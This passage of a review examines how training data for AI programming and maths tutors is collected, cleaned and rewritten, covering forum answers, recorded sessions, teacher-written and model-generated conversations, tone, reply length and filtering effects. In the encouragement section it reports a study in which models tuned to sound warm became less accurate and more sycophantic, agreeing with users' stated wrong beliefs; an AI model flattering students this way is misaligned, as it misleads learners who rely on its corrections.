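The order of the steps differs too. In the 2024 account, GPT-4o corrected the grammar before the assistants judged the pairs, and in the 2025 account it did so afterwards. If GPT-4o went first, the assistants judged the tone of text it had already edited, and OpenAI's service received posts that no person had yet checked for private details. If it went second, the assistants saw the tutors' original wording, but neither report describes anyone checking GPT-4o's changes before training. Vassar and colleagues write that the team repeated steps when necessary, so it may have used both orders.

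### How expert the tutors are

Ross and colleagues call their data "expert" answers. The tutors had training and knew the course, and senior colleagues had approved the answers that were kept. But the typing errors and casual style suggest that many tutors wrote in a hurry. They could also leave a lot unexplained because their students had the same slides, labs and deadlines. The forum data also doesn't show whether students could use the answers.

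Knowing a subject well doesn't make someone a Socratic teacher either. To move tutors away from a didactic style, Michelene Chi and colleagues had them hold back explanations and feedback and prompt the students instead (*Learning from Human Tutoring*, 2001). The students learned just as much. So tutors can teach by prompting when asked, but answers collected from their ordinary work may contain far more explaining.

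Recordings of paid tutoring show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. For *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) used more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions from Polygence, which pairs high-school students with tutors who hold or are working towards advanced degrees. Perczel and Chow founded and run the company. In the 80,000 hours they analysed, students spoke close to 30% of the words. Tutors averaged 72 words per turn, and turns that contained questions had an average of 1.5.

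These tutors were much less talkative than chat models, most of which wrote 150 to 300 words per turn in tests with a simulated student. The tutors still did more than two thirds of the talking. Counting questions also doesn't distinguish those that led the student to the next step from those that just asked when to meet again.

To get clean transcripts from the recordings, Perczel and colleagues kept projects in which one student had worked with one tutor throughout, and used separate audio tracks to identify the speakers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then fixed the grammar, cut interjections such as "uh-huh", removed personal anecdotes and merged fragments into orderly turns. People spot-checked the results. None of these steps separated good tutoring from bad, so a model trained on the transcripts learns from the average tutor in the collection.

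Much of the recorded time also has little to do with hints. The projects last four to six months and end in a product such as a paper or a podcast. Building rapport takes up to a quarter of the first session, and explaining concepts and helping with code or data together take about a quarter of all the time. This material is valuable for training a model to work with a student for months, but most of it is irrelevant to a tool that explains compiler errors.

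### Teachers who write for the purpose

Researchers can also pay teachers to write new answers instead of searching old ones for good examples. *ConvoLearn* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026) recruited 500 US teachers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned each teacher two of 21 ways of teaching, such as "error analysis" or "critical thinking". The teachers read definitions and examples and then took a quiz, which 72 failed. Those who passed were asked to hold six conversations about Earth science, each with ten messages from the teacher and ten from the student. The 323 teachers who completed everything had an average of 10.9 years' experience.

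The student, "Jamie", was simulated by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The system prompt described a confused pupil of 12 or 13 who writes one or two sentences at a time and doesn't use technical terms before the teacher introduces them. The teachers saw the correct answer to Jamie's question and a reminder of the approach to use.

The researchers collected 3,076 conversations and first filtered out those in which teachers might have used a chatbot to write their replies. Their website counted keystrokes. Typing a reply takes roughly one keystroke per character and pasting one takes almost none, so the team dropped conversations that averaged half a keystroke per character or less. Any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.6 would have kept 84 to 89% of the conversations, but a cut-off of 0.7 would have kept only 56%.

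The choice of 0.5 therefore made little difference, but this doesn't show that the check detects machine-written text. It will pass a chatbot's reply that a teacher has retyped, and it may reject an honest reply that a teacher has dictated.

After this check and the removal of duplicates, errors and incomplete conversations, 2,155 conversations remained. A teacher and GPT-4o then rated each one independently, with a weighted kappa of 0.68 between their ratings. The researchers removed 21 conversations that either rater had flagged as harmful and released the other 2,134. For training, they also dropped 616 conversations in which both raters had flagged the same fault, including 424 that were vague, and 268 with low overall ratings, which left 1,250. Where the two raters were far apart, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a third judge to decide.

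ConvoLearn thus has the second judgement that the UNSW data lack, although a model supplied it. It also removes vague teaching, which the UNSW criteria address only with the general word "helpful". But the rating form covered how well the teacher used the assigned approach, not whether the teacher gave away the answer. Some approaches even call for giving it away. In the published example of "thinking aloud", Jamie asks which human activities might raise global temperatures, and the teacher reasons aloud that cars burn fuel and release carbon dioxide, which traps heat.

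The simulated student, Jamie, also limits the data. Only 61% of the teachers who finished rated Jamie's realism 4 or 5 out of 5. This affected some teaching approaches more than others. For example, teachers who were supposed to draw on the student's cultural background struggled because Jamie didn't have one.

There is some evidence that the ratings capture more than the style of this one exercise. The researchers trained a classifier on them and applied it to transcripts of real mathematics lessons, which expert observers had already scored. Its scores correlated weakly (at most 0.26) with several of the observers' scores.

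Sharma and colleagues then used the 1,250 conversations to tune Mistral-7B, a small open model. In a blind comparison, 31 teachers rated short conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The tuned model averaged 3.49, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.56, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 3.82. Only Gemini's lead over the tuned model was statistically significant. The two commercial models had received only the name of the approach and a few general instructions.

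This is a good result for a model of that size, but it doesn't show how much the training data contributed, because the teachers didn't rate the untuned Mistral-7B. An earlier version of the paper included that comparison and reported a large gain, with 4.10 for the tuned model, 2.59 for the untuned one and 2.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The later version, where the tuned model no longer scores above Claude, calls the evaluation a small-scale proof of concept. It also warns that imitation teaches a model the surface form of good teaching, but not necessarily when a given move is appropriate.

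### Conversations written by models

Researchers can also have models write both sides of the conversation, without human teachers. *SocraticLM* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a large early project, used GPT-4 in three roles: a teacher, a student, and a "dean" that checked the teacher's replies before the student received them. The resulting dataset, SocraTeach, contains about 35,000 conversations generated from about 11,000 primary-school maths problems.

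The dean's instructions resemble a rule for selecting hints. The teacher may explain directly if the student lacks common knowledge or doesn't understand a concept. Otherwise the teacher must not give the answer, either as a statement or as a rhetorical question, and must point out any mistake with a question. The reply must also be fluent and sound like a teacher.

When a teacher's reply failed, the dean rewrote it instead of discarding it. In one problem, Julie reads 12 pages of a book on one day and twice as many on the next. When the student guessed 12 for the second day, the teacher asked for the result of 12 times 2. The dean changed this to a question about how many pages Julie would have read, so the student still had to choose the calculation.

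Such a filter can also introduce errors. In one example from the dean's instructions, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The teacher asks how many she sold in May, and the student adds 48 to half of 48 and answers 72, which is the correct total for both months. The example's model answer treats 72 as a calculation error and includes a request to redo the same sum, which would give 72 again. Because GPT-4 played both teacher and dean, the check was also likely to miss mistakes that GPT-4 tends to make.

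Gaps in model-written data are easy to fill by generating more. The simulated students were too capable, so Liu and colleagues generated another 22,000 single exchanges, including 10,000 in which the student answered wrongly. They then tuned ChatGLM3-6b, a small open model. It recognised 83% of wrong answers in the tests, but only 33% when tuned without those 10,000 exchanges.

Training on the tutoring conversations alone also made the model worse at mathematics. Its accuracy on a standard set of school problems fell from 62% to 31%. Adding ordinary solved problems to the training data brought it back to 61%, so a training set of only good hints may be a poor one.

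*SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026) applied the same idea to Python debugging, with stricter checks. It started with faulty programs from four existing collections. For each program, GPT-5-mini wrote a teaching plan, then played both the tutor and three versions of a student: receptive, uncertain and persistent. The persistent student was wrong in 35% of replies. When the student proposed new code, software ran it against tests so that the tutor could respond to what the code did.

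A second model, GPT-5.6-luna, checked the plans, the students' messages and whole conversations. A checker also tested whether each tutor reply was technically correct and fitted the current step of the plan. Each failure led to a new attempt, up to three times.

The process produced 1,213 accepted conversations with 8,493 tutor replies, and the researchers removed 310 inconsistent replies before training. The maximum was 1,260 conversations, three for each of the 420 training programs, so about 96% were accepted. The UNSW assistants had kept 21%. We can't infer much about quality from this difference, because the models could retry until a reply passed, and Kopytskyi and colleagues describe no human review of the accepted conversations.

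They used the data to tune a model with 7 billion parameters and compared it with GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The tuned model revealed the solution too early in 20 of 159 test conversations (13%), and GPT-4o did so in 53 (33%). A model, with a human check on 40 replies, also scored the tuned model's questions higher. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate, scoring 1.86 out of 2 against the tuned model's 1.79.

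The test conditions favoured the tuned model in two ways. First, it worked from plans that GPT-4o had written and another model had checked, because 41 of the 52 valid plans the tuned model wrote itself contained technical errors. Second, GPT-5-mini played the students in both the training data and the test.

### Realism, cost, privacy and control

| Source | Realism | Main cost | Privacy | Control over hinting |
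|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answers (GuideLM) | Real questions and answers, but no record of what the student did next | Reading 2,500 pairs to keep 528 | Real posts; lecturers could withdraw their courses | Selection afterwards |
| Recorded tutoring (TeachLM) | Real students and tutors over several months | Transcribing and cleaning the audio | Real students' voices; consent at every session | None beyond the choice of tutors |
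| Teachers with a simulated student (ConvoLearn) | Real teachers, artificial student | Pay for hundreds of teachers and raters | No children took part | Instructions beforehand, ratings afterwards |
| Models in every role (SocraTeach, SocraticRepair) | Artificial on both sides | Fees for generating and checking text | No conversations with real people | Rules applied to every reply |

Researchers have the least control over hinting in the sources with the most realistic students. Having people act as students does not easily solve this, because they find the role hard. Perczel and colleagues judged that even testers with subject knowledge, themselves included, played students poorly, and they report that Google's education team found conversations with paid actors too noisy for training.

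Models also don't imitate students well without special preparation. When Perczel and colleagues prompted a model to act as a student, it wrote 66 words per message and asked about two questions in each. Real students talking to GPT-4 wrote about 26 words per message and seldom asked more than one question. The imitation improved after the researchers trained the model on real students' messages, but this again requires private data. In SocraticRepair, the model playing a confused student had the correct program in its prompt.

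Privacy is also hard to protect with a script, because pattern matching can find an email address but not a remark about someone's illness. Perczel and colleagues also removed tutors' backgrounds, opinions and life stories, which will have made the conversations somewhat less natural. At UNSW, the right to withdraw removed two thirds of the courses from the data. Model-written conversations avoid most of these problems, which Liu and colleagues list as an advantage.

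How realistic a tutor model's training data must be depends on the tutor's task. For a tool like DCC Help, which explains one error at a time, the student's error should be real, but the answer doesn't have to come from an old forum post. Teachers could write new answers to real errors. Lee Solano and colleagues used a cheaper alternative, 40,000 model-written explanations of real students' errors. A tutor that has to hold a conversation also needs examples of what real students write after a hint. Single forum answers and invented students are poor substitutes for these examples.

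## Tone, length and fit to the question

A model trained on a tutor's answers can learn their register, warmth, length and fit to the question, as well as how to give hints. Register is how formal or casual the wording is, warmth is how encouraging or dismissive it is, and fit is whether the kind of help matches what the student asked for. The table varies one trait at a time, using made-up replies to a student who wants a hint about the array program.

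| Trait | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Register | "Which elements has the program assigned by the end of the loop?" | "Which ones have you filled by the time the loop's done?" |
| Warmth | "You're close. Which elements have a value when the loop ends?" | "Read your own loop. Which elements have a value when it ends?" |
| Length | The question alone | The question after three paragraphs on how C stores arrays |
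| Fit | The question, sent to a student who asked for a hint | The same question, sent to a student who asked what "uninitialised" means |

A rater can judge register, warmth and length from the reply alone. To judge fit, the rater also has to read the student's message and work out what the student wanted.

### Formal data, informal model

For GuideLM, Ross and colleagues wanted answers that were "formal in tone and not dismissive". This single criterion covers both register and warmth, so a friendly answer full of slang fails it, and so does a formal but dismissive one. They then had GPT-4o correct the answers' grammar, spelling, punctuation and spacing and format the code. They call this step highly effective at improving the "formal style" of the data, but they give no measurement. Academics later rated the model's replies on nine properties, none of which concerns tone, so it is unknown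 how formal GuideLM's replies are.

In their 2024 report, however, Vassar and colleagues describe the earlier tuned model's language as more informal, like that of their tutors, although its training data had been screened for tone and corrected for grammar in a similar way. They compared that model, which was tuned from GPT-3.5, with the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on fifty real student questions.

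The two accounts are compatible. One describes the corrected data and the other describes a model's replies, and a reply can be casual by GPT-3.5's standards but formal by those of a student forum. The main reason, though, is probably that correcting spelling leaves register almost untouched. Take this made-up forum answer:

> hey, ur loop misses one. have another look at where i starts

A careful proofreader would change the hint to "Hey, your loop misses one. Have another look at where `i` starts." This keeps the greeting, the short sentences and the casual "misses one". A formal version would need different words and grammar, such as "The loop omits one element of the array. Consider the initial value of `i`."

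Linguists therefore measure register by counting grammatical features. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) counted 66 of them. They gave several models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human had written next. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("The loop starts at 1, leaving element 0 without a value") 5.3 times as often as the humans did, and nominalisations (such as "initialisation" where a person might write "set") 2.1 times as often.

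Versions of Meta's Llama 3 without instruction training were much closer to the human texts than the versions with it. The dense, noun-heavy style therefore seems to come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Asking a model to match the style of a sample does not remove it. Tuning on a few hundred tutor answers may have removed it, which would explain why the UNSW model sounded like its tutors, but nobody has counted these features in that model's replies.

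*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which compared seven instruction-tuned models in five registers, suggests testing whether tuning data has a human-like distribution of linguistic features. For GuideLM, this would mean comparing these features in the 528 answers before and after GPT-4o's corrections.

### What a model changes when it corrects grammar

A model may also change more than it was asked to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31 to 56% and used 40 to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

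Some edits changed the meaning. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote the opposite, that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" from the claim that America was not ready.

These figures probably overstate what happened to the UNSW answers. The models received an expert's comments on each essay, which encouraged changes to the content, and an opinion essay has more to rewrite than a short reply about C. GPT-4o was not among the three models. But the same kinds of change would especially harm a hint. Tutors use "you" and "your" to leave the work to the student, and a "perhaps" can keep a suggestion from becoming an instruction. If an edit swaps "before" and "after" in advice about a loop, the fine-tuned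 model learns the mistake.

A team can limit this with little effort by having software compare each answer before and after correction. Changes to spelling, capitals and punctuation can pass automatically. A person should check any answer in which a word has been added, removed or replaced by a different one.

### Encouragement

The UNSW criterion rules out dismissive answers but doesn't ask for encouraging ones. There is some evidence in favour of stopping there.

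In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on ordinary conversations in which the replies had been rewritten to sound warmer. The rewrites were meant to keep the same content. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, the gap grew to 11 points.

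Three of the models, tuned on cold, direct rewrites of the same replies, did about as well as the original models or better, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the problem. Students often state wrong beliefs, and a tutor model that has learned to validate people might agree with a student who thinks that C arrays start at 1.

The study did not test tutoring, and its definition of warmth includes casual wording along with empathy and validation. It therefore doesn't show whether a casual tutor who doesn't flatter would be less accurate. It does show that a change meant to affect only style can also affect correctness, so a team that adds encouragement to its training answers should test the tuned model on students' mistaken claims.

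The benefits of encouragement are less clear. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues studied 1,718 moments when university students seemed confused while using a tutor based on GPT-4o mini (*Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, 2026). Signs of understanding were no more common after replies that acknowledged the difficulty or offered encouragement than after other replies. They were more common after replies with an analogy, comparison or example.

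Polite wording doesn't impress teachers much either. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies by human tutors and seven models to the same pupils' mistakes. The models' replies were more polite, longer and harder to read than those of the expert tutors. Among replies to the same mistake, the more polite ones tended to get lower ratings for finding the error and guiding the pupil. Both studies are correlational, and a pupil who is about to give up may need a kind word for reasons that neither study measured.

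### Short answers as a goal and as a problem

A model learns how long its replies should be mainly from where the training answers stop. Each answer normally ends with an end-of-reply marker, which counts toward the loss like any other token, so training on short tutor answers makes the model's replies short.

Shorter replies were welcome at UNSW because DCC Help prints its explanations in a terminal window, where Vassar and colleagues found GPT-4o's replies overwhelming. GuideLM later proved more concise than GPT-4o. Sharmin and colleagues also found that students showed less understanding after longer replies and were more often confused again, though harder questions may have drawn the longer replies.

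A conversation can feel longer than it is. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators rated human tutors as less concise than an AI tutor, even though the conversations with the humans were shorter. One proposed explanation is that the human tutors started slowly while the AI seemed to be making progress.

Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026) at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, considered brevity a fault. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, they describe a model they built to answer questions on the forum of a large first-year calculus course. The forum is part of the online lecture notes, with a discussion space for each paragraph and exercise, so every question comes with the passage it refers to. The instructor had written the answers or checked those drafted by teaching assistants.

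The team removed questions about logistics and answers that were only links, which left 2,738 pairs. GPT-4o translated these from French into English. Unlike the UNSW group, the team did not select answers based on whether they gave hints. It set aside 150 questions for testing and used the other 2,588 for tuning.

The instructor had hundreds of questions to answer and wrote short replies, averaging 82 tokens. To keep the chat model from learning to answer so briefly, the team had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, write two longer versions of each reply. These averaged 1,337 tokens, including reasoning steps, and people checked 200 of them. The final training set contained 5,176 pairs, exactly twice the 2,588 originals, so it apparently did not include the short replies.

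The prompt for this step asked for a "medium-sized explanation" in a formal yet friendly tone, with politeness markers. It also asked for hints instead of a full solution when the passage contained an exercise with its solution. One published example shows how far the result could stray. A student had asked whether the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem could be used to find the supremum and infimum (the tightest upper and lower bounds) of the sequence

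aₙ = (−1)ⁿ + 1/n

The instructor replied that the theorem only shows that something exists and doesn't tell you how to find it. The longer version sets the theorem aside and solves the exercise step by step, giving a supremum of 1.5 and an infimum of −1. Both values are correct, but the solution wrongly gives −1 as the value of the sequence at n = 1. The first term is a₁ = −1 + 1 = 0, and the sequence comes arbitrarily close to −1 without reaching it. The rewriting turned a clarification into a solution and added an error, though one example can't show how often this happened.

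### Correct answers to a different request

The team used these pairs to tune a smaller, 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the same family. Five experienced calculus instructors then judged its answers to the 150 test questions.

| What the instructors judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.3% fully correct, 12% mostly correct |
| Relevance | 33.3% clear and focused, 43.3% verbose but relevant |
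| Match with what the student wanted | 44.7% full match |
| Comparison with the instructor's own answer | 36% as good or better, 64% worse |

The model's answers were correct far more often than they suited the question. It did best when students wanted an explanation, a correction or a full solution, and worst when they wanted a hint, a clarification or confirmation that something was right. Only 9% of the questions asked for hints, about 13 of the 150, so the result for hints is based on very few cases. Requests for confirmation were much more common, at 24%.

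In another published example, the model's answer fit the question poorly. A student asked whether one could study the limit of bₙ/aₙ instead of aₙ/bₙ when comparing two series. The instructor replied in one sentence that one could, but that it changes nothing because the point is that the limit isn't zero. The model's answer was also yes, but it continued for more than a hundred words about reciprocals and special cases, with three reminders to interpret the limit carefully. This might well make a student think the question was harder than it was.

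The model went live in autumn 2025. It replied to each question almost at once, and the instructor reviewed the reply within 24 hours. By 25 November, 154 students had asked 569 questions. The instructor endorsed 26.3% of the replies unchanged, edited 1.4%, added a comment to 27.6% and deleted 44.7%. (The share of full matches in the test was also 44.7%, by coincidence.) In interviews, the instructor attributed most deletions to replies that were too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student had in mind, rather than to factual errors.

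Students were more satisfied. Of the 105 survey respondents who had asked about course content, 61% said that the replies matched their questions well and another 20% said perfectly. Written comments from 54 people were split over length. About 35% liked detailed, step-by-step explanations, and about 33% preferred brief hints. Some students may want more help than others, but the same student may also want detail on a new concept and a hint on an exercise. The survey didn't ask about particular replies, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also doesn't show which replies taught students more.

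More than a third of respondents said they usually asked for hints to start an exercise, and just as many said the same of hints to continue one. These are shares of students, not questions, but they suggest that hints matter more in daily use than their 9% share of the test set implies.

### Did the lengthening cause the long answers?

The fine-tuned model's replies are long, plausibly because another model had added text to the training answers. Apparently all the answers it learned from were long. A lengthened answer has about sixteen times as many tokens as the instructor's original, so most of what the fine-tuned model learned to reproduce was the other model's writing.

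The study did not isolate this cause, though. Its base model was already a reasoning model, a type that tends to write at length, and the team reports no version tuned on the short originals. The prompt may also have contributed to the poor fit, because it included the instruction to "mainly give hints", whatever the student had asked. That would not suit the many students who only wanted to know whether a step was right. It also included an instruction to keep hints clear and concise, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep the replies short.

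The live results are even harder to interpret, because the system changed during the semester. Barghorn and colleagues added a separate model that sorted questions by type, and a tailored prompt for each type. They don't report how many replies the instructor deleted before and after this change.

A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same base model on the same questions, one with the instructor's short answers and one with the long versions, and have instructors rate both models blind. Training a third copy on the added reasoning followed by the instructor's short answer would show whether a model can reason at length and still reply briefly.

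### Training pairs that teach fit

The model can learn to fit its answers to the question only if the training set pairs different kinds of request with different kinds of answer. The EPFL instructor's list of question types is a good start. It includes questions about the lecture, misunderstandings of an exercise, and requests for a hint, for a check of an answer or for a full solution. The table applies a similar list to the array program, using made-up messages.

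| Request | Student's message | Fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "What does 'uninitialised' mean?" | "The program hasn't stored a value in that variable yet." |
| Check | "I've changed the loop to start at 0. Is that right?" | "Yes, it now fills all ten elements." |
| Hint | "Where should I look?" | "Write down every value `i` takes in the loop." |
| Full solution | "Just send me the fixed code." | "I'll leave the fix to you. Which elements does your loop fill?" |
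| No stated request | The program, pasted without a question | "What did you expect it to print?" |

If the training set has no direct answers like the first two, the model could learn to reply to every message with a question, even when the student has already done the work and only needs confirmation.

When a student asks for a full solution, fitting the reply to the request conflicts with the aim of giving only hints. The EPFL instructors judged whether the type of reply matched the student's request, and a tutor who hands over a solution on demand meets that standard. Teams that want hints therefore have to decide separately which requests to grant. Refusing some requests need not put students off. In *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), students in a programming course often asked for finished code, but they generally responded well to hints and felt that the tutor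 supported independent learning. They also often sent code without a question and expected the tutor to guess what they wanted, so a training set needs examples of that too.

A team can use labels to find which kinds of request are rare, then collect or write more of them. If the EPFL tuning questions had the same mix as the test questions, only about 230 of the 2,588 asked for hints. Pairing the same program with several requests, each with its own answer, would also help. Otherwise the model may learn to respond to the bug in the code and ignore what the student said about it.

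People can probably apply such labels consistently. The EPFL instructors agreed in 90% of cases on whether a reply matched the student's expectation, but in only 62% on relevance, partly because some saw extra detail as support and others as clutter. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. Having a model apply the labels looks riskier, because OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the instructors in only 55.3% of cases on average across correctness, relevance and completeness, and was less reliable on the last two.

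How many kinds of request a training set needs depends on the tool. DCC Help always sends the model the same request, which is to help the student understand an error, so its training set can cover fewer kinds than a forum assistant's. But GuideLM's training data came from forum questions, and Ross and colleagues don't report how many of the 528 pairs explain an error message.

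## What data cleaning does to the tuned model

A team can change a set of tutor answers in five ways before training on it. The table shows each change applied to made-up forum answers about the array program.

| Operation | Example | Intended effect on the model | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Remove an answer that gives the corrected loop, together with its question | It gives solutions less often | It sees fewer questions of that kind |
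| Redacting | Delete a student's name and a link to the slides | It can't repeat them | It copies the gap, as in "See for an explanation" |
| Correcting | Change "arrays start at 1" to "arrays start at 0" | It makes fewer such mistakes | It learns any error that the corrector adds |
| Rewriting | Turn the corrected loop into a question about which elements the loop fills | It learns a hint for the same student question | It learns the rewriter's habits, such as length |
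| Rebalancing | Write more answers that ask for missing code | It asks for missing code more often | It asks even when the code is there |

The UNSW group dropped, redacted and corrected. The long versions of the EPFL instructor's answers are an example of rewriting.

Rebalancing can have a large effect with very few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a language model from Meta on 1,000 single question-and-answer pairs, then repeated the training with 30 conversations added. Across ten test conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46.

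### The first and second UNSW models

The UNSW group trained an early model, FT1, before anyone had filtered the forum answers by hand. Vassar and colleagues write that it had "prohibitive quality issues", so they asked the senior assistants to judge the pairs. They trained a second model, FT2, on the 528 pairs the assistants kept, and call it "far improved".

This is the most direct evidence of what filtering did for a tutor model, but it is limited. Vassar and colleagues don't describe FT1's faults or give any scores for it, and they left it out of their comparison of models on fifty student questions. FT2 may therefore have been more correct, better at hinting, or just more fluent.

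Even if FT2 was better in every respect, filtering changed several things at once. If FT1 was trained on all 2,500 pairs, which the published account doesn't confirm, its training data included about 625 pairs unrelated to programming. A model trained on those might respond to a compiler error with a remark about deadlines. Removing them could have fixed the worst problems without anyone judging whether the answers gave hints.

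The amount of training probably changed too. With the same number of epochs, 528 pairs give about a fifth as many training steps as 2,500, so FT2's weights would have stayed closer to GPT-3.5's. If too much training on untidy text had made FT1 worse, even 528 random pairs might have produced a better model. The group also repeated its cleaning steps as it went along, so the grammar corrections may have differed.

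*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes how a comparison of this kind can mislead. Results from successive versions of its training corpus had suggested that smaller sets were better, but the versions also differed in other ways. A controlled test then compared a model trained on 15,607 examples chosen for well-structured reasoning with one trained on 15,607 random examples. They scored 69.5 and 69.0, a difference well within chance variation. A model trained on all 62,562 examples also scored 69.5.

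### A test that would separate the causes

A team could measure the separate effects of filtering and correction by training four models from the same base model, each on 528 pairs for the same number of epochs. Two would train on the pairs the assistants kept, and two on a random sample of the 1,853 judged pairs about programming. In each group, one model would get the corrected text and the other the tutors' original spelling.

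Teachers would then rate the models' replies to the same student errors without knowing which model wrote each one. They would mark separately whether a reply is correct, whether it gives the solution and whether it offers a next step. Repeating each training run a few times would show how much the results vary by chance. The teachers would need to rate about 250 replies per model to detect, under the usual statistical standards, a fall from 25% to 15% in the share of replies that give the solution.

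A fifth model, trained on all 1,853 programming pairs, would show whether a larger set makes up for weaker answers.

The UNSW group has published no such test, but researchers outside tutoring have tried both halves of it. For the filtering half, Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller model on 2,000 filtered answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites and another copy on 2,000 unfiltered ones. They had ChatGPT grade the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher.

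The filter kept highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and excluded those written in the first person or referring to other answers. The gain could therefore come from quality, length or style. The 1,200-character minimum, about 200 words, would discard nearly every good hint. A grader scoring helpfulness might also rate solutions above hints.

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of correcting training data. They tuned one copy of Llama 2, an open model, on 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. They tuned a second copy on the same 100 summaries after removing or replacing every statement that the hospital notes didn't support. Two sixth-year medical students checked both models' summaries for 20 other patients, without knowing which model had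 produced each one.

The model tuned on the original summaries made 2.60 unsupported statements per summary, and the one tuned on the cleaned summaries made 1.55. Both left out about the same number of key facts, so cleaning reduced the unsupported statements it targeted without making the summaries less informative. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the number of unsupported statements varied widely between summaries and there were only 20 summaries per model.

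The same study tested few-shot prompting, which here meant putting five of the doctors' summaries in GPT-4's prompt as examples instead of training it. GPT-4 made 0.70 unsupported statements per summary with the original examples, 0.40 with cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. These differences are small, but they suggest that uncleaned examples can be worse than none.

### Why a few solutions in the data matter

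A filter will miss some answers that give solutions, and SFT doesn't treat them as mistakes. Suppose the training set contains many similar questions, and tutors answered a share q of them with a solution and the rest with a hint. If the model gives a solution with probability p, and we treat the choice as a single token, the average loss is:

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope is zero where p = q, so the loss is lowest when the model gives solutions as often as the tutors did. With q = 0.13, the loss is 0.386 at p = 0.13 but 0.607 at p = 0.01. If a model had almost stopped giving solutions, further training would therefore push its rate back towards 13%.

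In practice, the tuned model may not closely match the rate at which tutors gave solutions. It starts at the base model's rate, and a few epochs of training may leave it between the two. Its rate can also vary by type of question. If tutors gave solutions mainly for missing semicolons, the model may do the same and give hints for other problems.

How the software chooses each token also matters. If it always takes the most probable one, a habit at 13% may rarely show, but one at 60% may appear almost every time.

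*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model that learned a mixture. Its training set combined twenty patterns of behaviour, each of which consisted of answering three of six types of task and refusing the other three. After SFT, no single pattern dominated. Reinforcement learning then drove the probability of one pattern towards 1.

The medical results also fit this account. The doctors' original summaries averaged 2.86 unsupported statements each, close to the 2.60 in summaries written by the model trained on them. But cleaning the training summaries lowered the model's average only to 1.55. Some unsupported statements may have survived the cleaning, and the model may also have tended to make up statements regardless of the summaries it was trained on.

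### How many of the 528 pairs may be unsuitable

The assistants rejected 53% of the 2,500 pairs as unsuitable, or about 1,325. Let e be the share of unsuitable answers that an assistant passes by mistake. If 1,325 is the number of unsuitable answers that the assistants caught, the number that they missed is:

1,325 × e / (1 − e)

| Unsuitable answers passed by mistake (e) | Unsuitable pairs kept | Share of the 528 |
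|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 3% |
| 2% | 27 | 5% |
| 5% | 70 | 13% |
| 10% | 147 | 28% |

Even if careful assistants caught 95% of the unsuitable answers, about one in eight of the pairs they kept would be unsuitable. The share is this high because the assistants rejected about five unsuitable answers for every two they kept. If only a tenth of the programming answers had been unsuitable, the same error rate would have left about half a percent of the kept pairs unsuitable.

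The 5% error rate is only an illustration, because nobody measured the assistants' actual rate. The calculation also assumes that every rejected answer deserved rejection, that the five assistants were equally careful and that no administrative pair got through. Answers also counted as unsuitable if they used slang or referred to a lab, so fewer than 70 of the pairs would give solutions. If 40% of the 70 did, that would be 28 pairs, or 5% of the training set.

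A second reading would help a lot and would take about nine hours at one minute a pair. If another assistant reread the 528 pairs and also missed 5% of the unsuitable ones, only three or four of those would remain. In practice, the second assistant would miss more, because a solution phrased as a question is likely to fool both readers.

Many forum answers combine a good explanation with a finished fix, so dropping them discards the explanation along with the fix. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a way to keep these mixed examples. During training, the prompt for a mixed example includes an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, which for a tutor could be "Also give the corrected code". The model should then link the fix to that instruction and leave it out when the instruction is absent.

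If every example includes the instruction, the wanted behaviour may come to depend on it too, and the unwanted behaviour can return when the instruction is absent. The study therefore leaves the instruction out of clean examples and repeats those examples more often, under varied prompts. This preserved more of the wanted behaviour and limited the spread of the unwanted behaviour. The method might make some of the 1,325 rejected answers in the UNSW data usable, with the 528 kept pairs as the clean examples.

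### Answers based on facts the question doesn't contain

Suppose a student posts "Why does my program print 0?" without any code, and a tutor who saw the program in the lab replies, "Look at where your loop starts." The hint is good and accurate, but the training pair doesn't include the program, so the model learns to make specific claims about code it can't see.

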